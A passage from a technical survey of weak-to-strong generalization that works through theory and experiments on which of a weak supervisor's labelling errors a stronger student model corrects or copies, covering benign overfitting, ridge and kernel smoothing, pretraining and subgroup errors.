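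Statisticians call this benign overfitting, meaning that a model fits the errors in its training labels without repeating them on new inputs. If we sort the numbers into two classes by sign, the supervisor gets about 22% of inputs wrong. The student repeats nearly all of these errors on its training inputs and makes none on new ones. If the student also had $\zeta$ as a feature, it would learn to reproduce the supervisor's noise on new inputs, and its mean squared error there would rise from 0.16 to 0.40.

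Benign overfitting therefore depends on what the student uses to memorize. Xue and colleagues prove that it occurs when the leftover features share no pattern across training inputs. Real networks do not always meet this condition. Nakkiran and Bansal's image network also fitted every wrong label, but it then mislabeled new cats at a similar rate.

### Does expansion theory require underfitting?

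Xue and colleagues object that Lang and colleagues' expansion theory and Shin and colleagues' version of it attribute correction entirely to underfitting, where the student does not fit the wrong labels in its training data. In Xue and colleagues' own example, the student corrects its supervisor's errors without underfitting, so they consider expansion theory incomplete.

The objection applies more to the usual explanation of the expansion theorem than to the theorem itself. The theorem's error rates and its measure of robustness are probabilities over all possible inputs, and the training inputs are a negligible part of these. On new inputs, the student in the example disagrees in sign with about 22% of the supervisor's answers, and every disagreement is a correction. The counting identity from the expansion proof then gives a true error of $0.22+0.22-2\times0.22=0$. So the student can overfit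 its training labels and still underfit the supervisor across all inputs. Charikar and colleagues' inequality also measures disagreement over the whole population, and it holds here with equality, since $0.40-0.16=0.24$.

Part of the objection still holds. The expansion theorem assumes a student that already disagrees with its supervisor on new inputs and labels neighbouring inputs consistently. It doesn't explain how training on a finite sample produces such a student. The argument that fitting wrong labels would force mistakes elsewhere fails if the student has enough spare features to memorize those labels. Xue and colleagues do explain how training produces such a student, at least for linear students. Their example also shows that a training loss near zero is no evidence that a student has copied its supervisor, so researchers have to measure disagreement on inputs outside the training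 set.

### Ranking supervisors without true labels

The expression for the shortfall contains the true labels, but an upper limit on it does not. For any vector of labels,

$$\text{shortfall}\le C\,\|P_s(I-P_w)\|_{\text{op}}^2$$

apart from the vanishing term, where $C$ is the mean square of the true labels. The operator norm $\|\cdot\|_{\text{op}}$ is the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen any vector. It describes the worst case, in which the truth lies mostly in directions that the supervisor misses and the student can learn. Anyone with the two models and some unlabelled inputs can compute it.

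Xue and colleagues tested whether this norm predicts which supervisors lead to better students. In each experiment, they used the same student and varied the supervisor.

| Task | Student | Supervisors | What they trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three properties of molecules | MolBERT | 150 small transformers | Linear layer |
| Two sets of moral judgements | NV-Embed-v2 | 22 embedding models | Linear layer |
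| Science questions, product reviews and reading comprehension | Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | Whole model |

In all eight datasets, student error increased with the norm, and Xue and colleagues describe the rank correlations as strong. The Qwen-7B results matter most for weak-to-strong experiments because training changed the whole model, so the theory of fixed representations doesn't apply exactly.

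The norm also predicted the student's error better than model size did. The 150 small transformers had three widths and between one and 50 rounds of pretraining. Some of the narrower ones produced better students than wider ones, probably because they had trained for longer. Among the smaller language models, size was a poor guide to the student's error, while the norm still tracked it closely.

Computing the norm for real models requires several choices that the theory doesn't determine. Nobody knows the exact principal directions, so Xue and colleagues kept the directions whose variance exceeded a fixed fraction of the largest. They treated the amount of shrinkage as a free parameter, because early stopping and other details of training contribute to it. As the representation for the language models, they used the activations of all layers before fine-tuning, after the last layer alone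 had given worse results.

The molecular and moral-judgement experiments used the same settings for every dataset. For the language models, the reported correlation on each dataset is the best from up to 98 combinations of settings. Choosing the best one requires knowing the students' true errors, so the reported correlations are somewhat inflated, and the method was not fully label-free in that experiment. But the correlation was still around 0.6 with the worst settings, so tuning cannot account for most of it.

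A more basic limitation is that the norm does not depend on the task. For a given set of product reviews, it is the same whether the labels record the reviewer's opinion or the type of product, although a supervisor could be good at predicting one and bad at predicting the other. The norm probably works in these experiments partly because supervisors with better general features leave less for the student to get wrong on most tasks. Such supervisors are also more accurate, which could produce much of the correlation. The norm also gives only one number for a whole dataset, so it can rank supervisors but does not identify which errors a student will keep.

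### Equal supervisor errors, different students

The projection identity also accounts for Li and Cai's two cases. Each case has two supervisors with squared errors of 8 and 2, an average of 5, but the student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other. The student would have an error of 2 even with true labels.

| | Error of 8 | Error of 2 | The two students | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | Student can't express it | Student can express it | 2 and 4 | 3 |
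| Case 2 | Student can express it | Student can't express it | 10 and 2 | 6 |

On average, the students are better than their supervisors in the first case and worse in the second. More generally, if a supervisor's error is $R$ and the student's error when trained on true labels is $a$, the projection student's error can be anywhere between $a$ and $a+R$.

This matters when combining several supervisors, because weighting them by accuracy can give almost no weight to one whose large errors the student would have removed. In a simulation with structured errors, Li and Cai found a rank correlation of only 0.34 between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student, compared with 0.70 when the errors pointed equally in all directions. They tested this only on artificial data, so it is unclear how large the difference is for real supervisors.

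These two cases differ in the supervisors' errors, which nobody can compute without knowing the truth. Li and Cai use a separate example to show that unlimited unlabelled data may not reveal whether a student will improve. Let $u$, $z$ and $v$ be independent properties of an input, each equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability. The student can express $u$ and $z$ but not $v$. There are two supervisors:

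$$\tilde y_1=2u+z+v,\qquad \tilde y_2=-2u+z-v$$

The truth is either $\tfrac12u+v$ or $-\tfrac12u-v$. Without true labels, the two possibilities look identical. The inputs and the supervisors' answers are the same, and so are the students, which learn $2u+z$ and $-2u+z$. But the errors are very different:

| | Truth is $\tfrac12u+v$ | Truth is $-\tfrac12u-v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
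| Its student | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Its student | 8.25 | 4.25 |

Training on supervisor 1 makes things worse by 1 under the first possibility and better by 3 under the second. The disagreement between supervisor and student is $\|v\|^2=1$ in both, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Any method that predicts from unlabelled data whether supervisor 1's student will improve must be wrong at least half the time under one of the two possibilities.

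The best way to combine the supervisors is just as uncertain. A student trained on a weighted average of their labels does best with weights of 5/8 and 3/8 if the first possibility is true, and with 3/8 and 5/8 if the second is. Equal weights are the safest choice, giving an error of 2.25 in either case, compared with a best possible error of 2. If the student could express the truth, which would then be $\tfrac12u$ or $-\tfrac12u$, each of the two students would be sure to gain exactly 1, the amount of its disagreement with its supervisor, but the best weights would still be unknown.

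Little information is missing, however. In this example, one noiseless true label is enough to tell the two possibilities apart. In general, for a linear student and $m$ supervisors, the best weights depend on at most $m-1$ unknown numbers, however many features the student has. Li and Cai prove that estimating these numbers from $n$ true labels gives weights whose average extra error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

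Xue and colleagues' results with unlabelled data don't contradict this, because those results rest on stronger assumptions about the supervisors. If a supervisor learned by least squares or ridge regression from plenty of true labels, the average product of its answers with the truth is at least as large as the mean square of its answers. Supervisor 1 in the example has a mean square of 6, but its average product with the truth is only 2 or −2, so it can't have learned that way. Knowing how the supervisors learned from the truth therefore rules out some possibilities, but Li and Cai show that the best weights can still be uncertain if the students' answers differ in a direction that none of the supervisors' training responds to.

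## From feature directions to regions of inputs

The projection account describes surviving errors as patterns over all inputs, while the voting account describes them as regions of inputs where most weak labels are wrong. The two accounts often identify the same errors, because a student's features also determine which inputs it represents similarly. The example with five groups of 100 inputs is small enough to show this by hand.

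### The vote inside a linear student

Write each correct label as 1 and each wrong label as −1, so that the student is right wherever its output is positive. The similarity of two inputs is the inner product of their feature vectors. Suppose it is 1 for an input with itself, 0.9 for two inputs in the same group and 0 for two inputs in different groups, and let $K$ be the 500 × 500 matrix of these similarities. A student that trains a linear layer on these features, with a ridge penalty of strength $\beta$, has the training outputs

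$$K(K+\beta I)^{-1}\tilde y$$

Suppose a pattern of labels is 1 on every input in one group and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying it by $K$ turns each 1 into $1+99\times0.9=90.1$ and leaves the zeros unchanged, so its eigenvalue is 90.1. If a pattern instead adds up to zero within each group, its eigenvalue is only 0.1, because when one input has the value $v$, the other 99 in its group add up to $-v$, and $K$ turns $v$ into $v-0.9v=0.1v$.

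Any set of labels is a sum of these two kinds of pattern, each group's average label and the deviations from it. Ridge regression keeps a share $\lambda/(\lambda+\beta)$ of a pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda$. With $\beta=10$, the student keeps $90.1/100.1\approx90\%$ of each group's average and $0.1/10.1\approx1\%$ of the deviations.

| | Average label | Output, correctly labelled inputs | Output, wrongly labelled inputs |
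|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, every group | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Case B, first group | −1 | none | −0.90 |
| Case C, first group | −0.6 | −0.52 | −0.54 |
| Case C, other groups | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

The signs match those of a majority vote. In case A, the wrong labels are deviations from a correct average, so they almost vanish. In the first group of case C, the 20 correct labels are deviations from a wrong average, and they vanish in the same way. This happens because the student is penalized for treating similar inputs differently, even though it has no rule about majorities.

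Neural networks can have a similar structure. While the weights stay near their starting values, the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes with each weight, serves as the features. Li and colleagues found that a few directions dominate this table on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos. Their proof that early stopping removes scattered errors relies on such directions, one for each cluster of inputs.

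### Fitting every label and still following the majority

Without a penalty, the student keeps all of both patterns and reproduces every training label, right or wrong. A new input behaves differently. It has a similarity of 0.9 with each of the 100 training inputs in its group, so the deviations, which add up to zero, cancel out. Its output is

$$\frac{90}{90.1+\beta}\times\text{the group's average label}$$

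which is 99.9% of the average when $\beta$ is close to zero. In case A, the student then repeats all 100 wrong labels on its training inputs and makes no errors on new ones. In case C, it gives the right answer for the 20 correctly labelled training inputs in the first group and the wrong answer for every new input there.

This is benign overfitting again. Each input has one feature that it shares with its group and one of its own. Its own feature accounts for the missing 0.1 of similarity and lets the student memorize that input's deviation. For new inputs, the result is the same as using only the shared features with a penalty of 0.1.

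*Mind the spikes* (2023) proves a more general version for kernel regression, which uses a similarity function instead of an explicit list of features. The paper's similarity function is a smooth curve plus a small, narrow spike at each input. Regression without a penalty uses the spikes to fit all the training labels, and otherwise approximates ridge regression with the smooth part alone. Real features rarely separate this cleanly. If a new input resembled one training input much more than the rest of its group, its prediction would also include some of that input's deviation.

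### Errors that share a feature

In the plain five-group example, the penalty changes the answers on training inputs but never the sign of a new input's output. The penalty matters much more when the wrongly labelled inputs share something across the groups. Suppose that the 100 wrongly labelled inputs in case A, 20 in each group, all contain a phrase that no other input contains, and that this phrase adds 0.05 to the similarity between any two of them and to each one's similarity with itself.

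This small change creates a third kind of pattern, roughly the difference between inputs with the phrase and those without it, with an eigenvalue of about 4. A strong penalty mostly removes this pattern, and a weak one mostly keeps it.

Early stopping has nearly the same effect as a penalty. After a training time $t$ (the number of steps times the step size), a student that starts from zero has fitted a share $1-e^{-\lambda t}$ of a pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda$. It fits 90% of a group's average by $t\approx0.026$, then 90% of the phrase, and 90% of the deviations of single inputs only by $t\approx23$, which takes about 900 times as long as the average.

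| Training | Group averages kept | Phrase pattern kept | Single-input deviations kept | Output for a new input with the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge penalty 10 | 90% | 29% | 1% | 0.09 |
| Stopped at $t=0.1$ | 100% | 33% | 1% | 0.08 |
| Ridge penalty 1 | 99% | 80% | 9% | −0.66 |
| Stopped at $t=1$ | 100% | 98% | 10% | −0.93 |

With the same features and labels, the student corrects the supervisor's error at a penalty of 10 and repeats it at a penalty of 1. It switches at a penalty of about 7, or at a stopping time of about 0.12. At $t=1$ the student has fitted only a tenth of the single-input deviations, so training can be short enough to prevent memorization but far too long to prevent the student from learning the supervisor's rule.

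### How much smoothing the supervisor left undone

A student can gain from a penalty only if smoothing improves the supervisor's labels. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, work out when smoothing helps for linear regression with random inputs. The supervisor fits noisy true labels with a ridge penalty and then labels fresh inputs. The student fits those labels, also with a ridge penalty, using the same features as the supervisor.

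Whether the student outperforms the supervisor depends first on the supervisor's penalty. If that penalty is at or above the best value for the supervisor, the student never does better. If it is lower, and the student has more training inputs than features, the student does better with any sufficiently small penalty of its own. A student with fewer inputs than features loses some information in its own training. Its penalty then has to lie between two limits, and in some cases no penalty works.

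Suppose, for example, that there are 500 features, the squares of the true weights add up to 1, and the supervisor fits 2,000 labels with noise of variance 1 and no penalty. Its squared error is about 0.33, all of it from noise. If the student has unlimited inputs, its penalty shrinks all the supervisor's weights by the same factor. Shrinking them by a quarter is best and lowers the error to 0.25. A supervisor with a well-chosen penalty would have had an error of about 0.24, so the student's penalty in effect makes up for the one the supervisor lacked.

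Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, find the same dependence in random-feature networks, which have a fixed random first layer and a trained last layer. They compare how fast the supervisor's and student's errors fall as the supervisor gets more true labels. The best possible rate is the same for both models, so no student improves on the rate of a well-tuned supervisor. But if the supervisor's penalty is so small that noise dominates its error, a student with a suitable size and penalty always has a better rate.

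In one case covered by the theorem, the supervisor's error doesn't fall with more labels, while the student's falls in proportion to $n^{-2/3}$, so 1,000 times as many labels make that error about 100 times smaller. This requires the student to smooth more than its supervisor. A "weak" supervisor in this setting can therefore be a model that is too flexible for its data, which doesn't describe a small language model supervising a large one very well.

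Moniri and Hassani's second result is closer to that situation. They let the student penalize some directions less than others, which is equivalent to giving it larger features in those directions. If one favoured direction lines up well enough with the truth, the student can beat even a supervisor with the best ordinary penalty. A large eigenvalue helps only if its direction lines up with the truth, and in the example above a larger eigenvalue would make the phrase more harmful.

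### The stopping window

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) study a setting without noise. Their supervisor is a narrow random-feature network that fits the true function as well as its few features allow, and their student is a much wider network of the same kind. The student could eventually reproduce the supervisor exactly, so training must stop early for it to outperform the supervisor.

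There is a limit to what it can gain. Let the truth $y$ have mean square 1 and the supervisor's error be $\varepsilon$. Because the supervisor is a projection of the truth onto its own features, Pythagoras' theorem gives

$$\tilde y=(1-\varepsilon)\,y+r,\qquad \|r\|^2=\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$$

where $r$ is orthogonal to $y$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the supervisor's answers contain 90% of the truth plus an unrelated pattern of mean square 0.09. A student that removes all of $r$ still lacks a tenth of the truth, so its error is $\varepsilon^2=0.01$. The same arithmetic applies to Xue and colleagues' example, where an error of 0.40 fell to 0.16.

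Medvedev and colleagues prove that a student in their setting cannot do better than roughly this square. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, show that the student can reach this limit, apart from a constant factor, and calculate when training has to stop. They sort patterns by degree, a measure of how quickly a pattern varies from one input to the next. The student learns low degrees first, and the supervisor's errors are mainly at the degrees that the supervisor was barely wide enough to learn. The best time to stop is after the student has learned the degree of the true pattern and before it reaches those errors. If training continues too long, the student copies the errors, and its own error returns to the size of the supervisor's.

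If the truth mixes several degrees, this window can be too short. In one example, the truth is mostly a slowly varying pattern with a small, faster-varying one added. By the time the student has learned the small part, it has also copied some of the supervisor's errors about the large part, so its error is of order $\varepsilon^{5/3}$ instead of $\varepsilon^2$. In a second example, the supervisor is too narrow to learn the faster part, so no stopping time improves the error by more than a constant factor.

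Oliveira and Paquette's formulas assume that the real networks behave much like a simpler Gaussian model, though their simulations match the formulas closely. Like the ridge results, the formulas predict only the total error. Identifying which inputs the student still gets wrong requires knowing which inputs each pattern covers, which depends on the student's features.

### What pretraining adds

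For a language model, pretraining sets most of these similarities before any weak label arrives. The effect on the five groups is easy to calculate. In case B, where the whole first group is mislabelled, keep the penalty at 10 and the similarity within groups at 0.9, but let inputs in different groups also be similar to each other:

| Similarity between groups | Output for a new input in the first group |
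|---|---|
| 0 | −0.90 |
| 0.5 | −0.70 |
| 0.8 | −0.21 |
| 0.89 | 0.44 |

Above a similarity of about 0.84, the 400 correct labels outweigh the 100 wrong ones and the student corrects the whole group. But it would produce the same outputs if the first group really did belong to the other class and the supervisor had labelled it correctly. The student would then be wrong about that group, because its features remove the distinction whether or not it is real.

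Researchers disagree about whether pretraining is necessary. Medvedev and colleagues' student has none and still outperforms its teacher. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call pretraining essential and prove that in their setting a student with random initial weights learns almost nothing, even from true labels. The two results concern different tasks. In Medvedev and colleagues' random-feature model, the truth consists of patterns that the student's random features pick up early in training. Yao and colleagues assume that the label depends on a single hidden direction in a space with very many dimensions, and in a way that gives a student starting from random weights almost no information about that direction.

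In this model, pretraining finds the direction in which unlabelled inputs vary most. If that direction is close enough to the hidden direction, training on weak labels moves the student closer until the supervisor's bias prevents further improvement. How close it has to be is uncertain. For three typical networks, the proof guarantees success only if the student starts within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the hidden direction, but in simulations about 50 degrees was enough. A random starting direction in many dimensions is almost exactly 90 degrees away.

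Yao and colleagues also tested copies of two language models saved throughout pretraining, 154 of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. They trained a linear layer on each copy to judge which chatbot reply was more helpful or more harmless, using labels from a one-billion-parameter supervisor. Students built on the earliest copies did worse than the supervisor, but with more pretraining their accuracy rose above the supervisor's and then levelled off.

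The students' accuracy closely followed that of a linear probe, a simple classifier used to measure how easily the right answer can be read from a model's features. For Pythia on the harmlessness task, probe accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in student accuracy. Much of this is expected, since the student was itself a linear classifier on the same frozen features. The result fits the similarity account, in which pretraining helps by putting replies that deserve the same label closer together, but it doesn't show which of the supervisor's errors the later students had stopped repeating.

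Full fine-tuning changes the features too, so the similarities between inputs change during training. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) analyses a student whose pretraining has narrowed the feature it needs to a subspace with $s$ of the $d$ total dimensions. The student has to find the exact direction from weak labels, which takes about $s^{3/2}$ examples, however large $d$ is. In a simulation with $s=128$ and $d=1{,}024$, the part of the student responsible for the task found the direction almost exactly. At the start of fine-tuning, the similarity between two inputs depends only on their differences within the subspace, and the student then learns which of those differences matter.

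Their theorem doesn't guarantee that the student will beat its supervisor on the task, because the supervisor's error limits how accurately the student is sure to find the direction. They call the student better because it learns the new task and keeps other skills that the supervisor never had. In the same simulation, features for a second task survived training on weak labels, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on true labels largely overwrote them. But the comparison is not quite even, because the weakly trained student also got inputs concentrated in the right subspace and specially transformed labels.

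Moniri and Hassani describe a related case in which the student and supervisor contribute different skills. Their example is conversation in an unfamiliar language, which requires logical reasoning, a skill that is hard to learn but useful everywhere, and vocabulary, which is easy to learn but specific to the language. A large student may have the reasoning from pretraining, and a small supervisor can teach it the vocabulary. They prove that after one training step on the supervisor's labels, the student's features respond to both the easy skill and the hard one, although the supervisor never learned the hard one. Longer training on the same labels could make the student lose the hard skill.

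### Where the theories disagree

The vote and the ridge calculation agree as long as the neighbourhoods come from the student's own features. Lang and colleagues took theirs from paraphrases, and a student's features may not group inputs the same way.

The phrase in case A is one source of disagreement. If the neighbourhoods are the five groups, correct labels outnumber wrong ones four to one in each, so someone who counted labels and assumed that the student answers consistently within each neighbourhood would predict no errors. But a student with a penalty of 1 gets every new input with the phrase wrong, an error rate of 20%. This does not contradict the expansion theorem, because the theorem requires a consistent student, and this one gives a fifth of each group a different answer from the rest.

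Researchers can at least detect this kind of inconsistency without true labels, by paraphrasing a review to remove the phrase and checking whether the student's answer changes. If it often does, the labels of neighbouring inputs are a poor guide to what the student has learned.

The opposite disagreement arises in case B when the student barely distinguishes the groups. When the similarity between them is 0.89, the vote within the first group is unanimous and wrong, yet the student gets every input right. The expansion theorem gives no guarantee in case B, but it doesn't rule out a correction, whereas the local vote incorrectly rules one out for this student.

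A paraphrase test wouldn't reveal this, because the student answers consistently within the first group and across all five. It would also show up as 100 disagreements with the supervisor, all in one place, just as it would if the student had erased a real distinction that the supervisor got right. A few true labels from the first group would distinguish the two cases.

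## When the supervisor's errors follow a subgroup

Supervisors often make most of their mistakes on one kind of input. A model that has mainly seen cows in pastures and camels in deserts may call a cow on a beach a camel. If it does this for nearly every such cow, these photos form a dense error region, and a student that labels each photo by a vote among similar ones should repeat the mistake. However, *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) gives a theory in which the student can drop errors that fill a whole subgroup. Whether it does depends on the student's features and on how much of its training data comes from the subgroup.

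### Core features and group features

In this model, core features, such as an animal's shape, determine the correct label. Group features, such as whether the background is typical for the animal, only indicate whether an input belongs to the majority or to a minority. The label is a number equal to a weighted sum of $d$ core features plus noise.

Both models train a linear layer on fixed features. The supervisor's features are the core features and the product of each core feature with each of its group features. These products let it learn a different rule for each group, although the same rule is correct for both. The student has the same core features and usually fewer products, never more. Liu and colleagues suggest that a strong model has learned in pretraining where cows and camels live, so it can represent a typical background very simply, while a weaker model has to do so in a more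 complicated way.

Both models have the core features, so both can represent the truth exactly. The supervisor's errors come only from estimating it from $n$ noisy labels. *Virtues and Pitfalls of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lei's slides on this work, separates this case from the more common explanation, in which the student has knowledge that the supervisor lacks. Here the student improves on the supervisor by using the same knowledge more efficiently.

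The result depends on the minority's share of three sets of data:

- $\eta_\ell$ is its share of the supervisor's labelled training data.
- $\eta_u$ is its share of the unlabelled inputs that the supervisor labels for the student.
- $\eta_t$ is its share of the test data, so $\eta_t=1$ means testing only on the minority.

### The two risk formulas

When $d$ and $n$ are both large, the supervisor's mean squared error, not counting noise in the test labels, is approximately

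$$\sigma_y^2\,\frac{d}{n}\left(p_T+\frac{(\eta_t-\eta_\ell)^2\,\|\mu_T\|^2}{\sigma_\xi^2}\right)$$

Here $\sigma_y^2$ is the variance of the label noise, and $p_T$ is one plus the number of the supervisor's group features. Each group feature adds $d$ products, so there are $d$ more weights to estimate from the same labels. In the second term in the brackets, the group term, $\mu_T$ is the average difference between minority and majority in the supervisor's group features, and $\sigma_\xi^2$ is how much those features vary within a group. The group term is zero if the test data have the same minority share as the supervisor's training data.

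The student's error is approximately

$$\sigma_y^2\,\frac{d}{n}\left(1+\|\Xi\|_F^2+\frac{\|(\eta_u-\eta_\ell)\,\mu_T+(\eta_t-\eta_u)\,\Xi\mu_S\|^2}{\sigma_\xi^2}\right)$$

plus a term that becomes negligible with enough unlabelled inputs. The vector $\mu_S$ is the difference between the groups in the student's group features. The matrix $\Xi$ measures how much the two models' group features overlap, and $\|\Xi\|_F^2$ is the sum of its squared entries. If the features have nothing in common, $\Xi=0$ and only the difference between $\eta_u$ and $\eta_\ell$ matters.

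### Errors on a whole subgroup can disappear

Suppose the minority makes up a tenth of the supervisor's training data, so $\eta_\ell=0.1$. The table gives the group terms as multiples of $M=\|\mu_T\|^2/\sigma_\xi^2$.

| | Minority inputs | Majority inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Student, no overlap, $\eta_u=0.1$ | 0 | 0 |
| Student, no overlap, $\eta_u=0.5$ | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Student with the supervisor's group features, any $\eta_u$ | 0.81 | 0.01 |

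The supervisor's products behave like a fitted line with a slightly wrong slope, whose error grows with distance from the mean of the training data. When the minority makes up 0.1 of the data, the mean lies a tenth of the way from the majority to the minority. The supervisor's error is then proportional to 0.9 on the minority and −0.1 on the majority, so its squared error is proportional to 0.81 and 0.01.

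A student that can't tell the groups apart learns the average of these errors over its own training inputs. If a tenth of those inputs come from the minority, the average is $0.1\times0.9-0.9\times0.1=0$. If half of them do, it is $0.5\times0.9-0.5\times0.1=0.4$, and the group term is 0.16.

For example, suppose $M=10$ and the supervisor has two group features. On minority inputs, the bracketed terms sum to $3+8.1=11.1$ for the supervisor. For the student, they sum to 1 with the skewed unlabelled data and 2.6 with the balanced data.

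Similar reasoning applies to the cows on beaches. Suppose the supervisor mislabels all of them, and the student's features record the animal but not the background. The student then represents a cow on a beach much as it does a cow in a pasture. If a tenth of the cows are on beaches, correct labels outnumber wrong ones nine to one, and the student corrects the whole subgroup. If half of the cows are on beaches, wrong labels are as common as correct ones, so neither label has a majority.

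So to predict which of the supervisor's errors the student will keep, we need to know more than where those errors are concentrated. We also need to know whether the student's features separate the subgroup from other inputs, as the projection account implies, and how common the subgroup is in the student's training data. Li and Cai prove that with several supervisors, even the correlations between their errors don't determine the student's accuracy.

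Balanced unlabelled data can also create new errors. On majority inputs, the student's group term rises to 0.16, compared with 0.01 for the supervisor. Liu and colleagues define unfairness as the difference in risk between the groups. By that definition this student is perfectly fair, but partly because the supervisor's errors on the minority have spread to the majority.

Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Trust*, tested fairness in language models, defined as an equal rate of positive predictions for two groups. Plain training on weak labels passed on only limited fairness. The students became fairer when both models trained with a penalty for treating the groups differently, so fairness may require intervening in the student's own training.

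### Two groups or one bell curve

Some of these results are affected by a simplification in the formulas, which treat data with a minority share of $\eta$ as a single bell curve centred between the two groups. When the data contain two separate groups, any two features that mark the minority are correlated, even if they measure unrelated things. A student that recognizes the minority through features different from the supervisor's could therefore copy part of the supervisor's errors on that group. The zeros in the table hold only for a student whose features don't distinguish the groups at all.

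The simplification also weakens one of the paper's warnings. Liu and colleagues calculate that with $\eta_\ell=0.4$, $\eta_u=0.1$ and no overlap, the student does worse than its supervisor on balanced test data if $M$ is above $12.5\,(p_T-1)$. They use a group term of $0.01M$ for the supervisor and $0.09M$ for the student. But $0.01M$ applies to inputs halfway between the groups. If half the test inputs belong to each group, the supervisor's term is the average of $0.36M$ and $0.16M$, or $0.26M$, and the student does better. The student's error still grows as $\eta_u$ moves away from $\eta_\ell$.

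### Four image datasets

Liu and colleagues tested that prediction on real photos. They took five pretrained image models, froze their features and trained only the final classification layer. This gave ten pairs per dataset, with the less accurate model in each pair as the supervisor. In each dataset, the class usually goes with some other property of the image:

| Dataset | Classes | Usual combination | Minority share |
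|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird, landbird | Waterbirds on water, landbirds on land | 5% |
| BFFHQ | Young face, old face | Young women, old men | 0.5% |
| BG-COCO | Cat, dog | Cats indoors, dogs outdoors | 5% |
| ImageNet-9 | Nine kinds of object | Background from the same class | 0% |

They trained one set of supervisors on balanced data and another on data with the original minority share. For each set, they varied the minority share in the unlabelled data and measured the student's gain over its supervisor on balanced test data. They also measured the gain in worst-group accuracy, a model's accuracy on the group where it is least accurate, though ImageNet-9 has no clearly defined worst group.

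As the unlabelled data become more balanced, the gain should rise with a balanced supervisor and fall with a skewed one. The table shows how many of the ten pairs changed in the predicted direction.

| Dataset | Balanced supervisor: average gain rose | Worst-group gain rose | Skewed supervisor: average gain fell | Worst-group gain fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 10 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| BFFHQ | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
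| BG-COCO | 9 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| ImageNet-9 | 7 | – | 9 | – |

The fall with a skewed supervisor is surprising because balancing the data is a standard way to reduce this kind of bias. When the student's data were as skewed as the supervisor's, the average gain across pairs was positive on all four datasets. More photos from the minority group then made most students worse, even on the group where they performed worst.

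A simpler explanation than the one about features is that a skewed supervisor presumably mislabels many minority photos, so adding more of these photos also adds more wrong labels. A theory based on voting would predict the same fall. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare students whose group features overlap with the supervisor's to different degrees. Liu and colleagues did this only in simulations, where less overlap led to larger gains, as the formula predicts.

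Other kinds of mismatch can do more damage. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) found that plain weak-to-strong training often left the student worse than its supervisors when the data changed. The paper's method, which trains on several supervisors and learns how much weight to give each, beat the alternatives by over 30% on tasks with shifted data. It also gave more weight to the more accurate supervisors, so accuracy may be a better guide in practice than Li and Cai's worst cases suggest.

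### Retraining on the student's most confident inputs

Liu and colleagues also propose a remedy that doesn't need to know which group an input belongs to. After the usual training, they keep only the unlabelled inputs on which the student is most confident, and retrain the student on the supervisor's labels for those. They also replace the usual loss with

$$\frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the student gives to the weak label and $q$ is between 0 and 1. As $q$ approaches 0, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy. A larger $q$ makes it cheaper to disagree confidently with a label. If the student gives the weak label a probability of 1%, the loss is about 4.6 under cross-entropy but only 1.4 with $q=0.7$.

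They tried this in two settings, a balanced supervisor with skewed unlabelled data and a skewed supervisor with balanced unlabelled data. Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 combinations of dataset, model pair and setting. The three exceptions all had a skewed supervisor. The table gives the mean improvement relative to the ordinary student, so a rise from 50% to 55% counts as 10%.

| Dataset | Average accuracy | Worst group, both settings | Worst group, balanced supervisor | Worst group, skewed supervisor |
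|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 7.0% | 21.1% | 10.1% | 32.2% |
| BFFHQ | 4.3% | 3.8% | 4.1% | 3.6% |
| BG-COCO | 7.5% | 7.7% | 11.8% | 3.7% |
| ImageNet-9 | 11.7% | – | – | – |

On Waterbirds, the remedy also did better than the confidence loss from the original OpenAI experiments.

With a skewed supervisor, most of the benefit came from selecting inputs. On Waterbirds, retraining on all the inputs instead of the confident ones lowered worst-group accuracy by 8.6 points, while going back to cross-entropy lowered it by 2.4. The confident inputs came almost entirely from the majority group, and nearly all of them had correct weak labels. Selecting them therefore undid the balancing and removed most of the wrong labels along with the minority photos.

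These improvements may be somewhat optimistic. Liu and colleagues tuned the share of inputs to keep and the value of $q$, using a fifth of the balanced test set when they needed validation data. Someone with only weak labels would have no such data.

Still, the supervisor's labels were the same before and after retraining, so the student's features must have allowed better answers than the student first gave. With a skewed supervisor, the student also improved on the minority after retraining almost entirely on the majority. It probably learned a rule from ordinary photos that also worked on unusual backgrounds, such as recognizing a waterbird by its shape. A correct label can spread to unlabeled inputs in much the same way.

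This can't work for every error. In the majority photos, the water predicts the label as well as the bird does, so training on the labels doesn't favor the bird over the water. If the student's pretrained features make the water easier to use, retraining on those photos could strengthen the error. That may be why worst-group accuracy improved much less on BFFHQ and BG-COCO than on Waterbirds when the supervisor was skewed, though Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

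## Which supervisor errors language models copy

Most of the evidence so far comes from images, small networks or fixed features. For language models, researchers have mainly measured how often a student repeats its supervisor's answers, right or wrong. Burns and colleagues did this in 2023 for text classification, chess and reward modelling.

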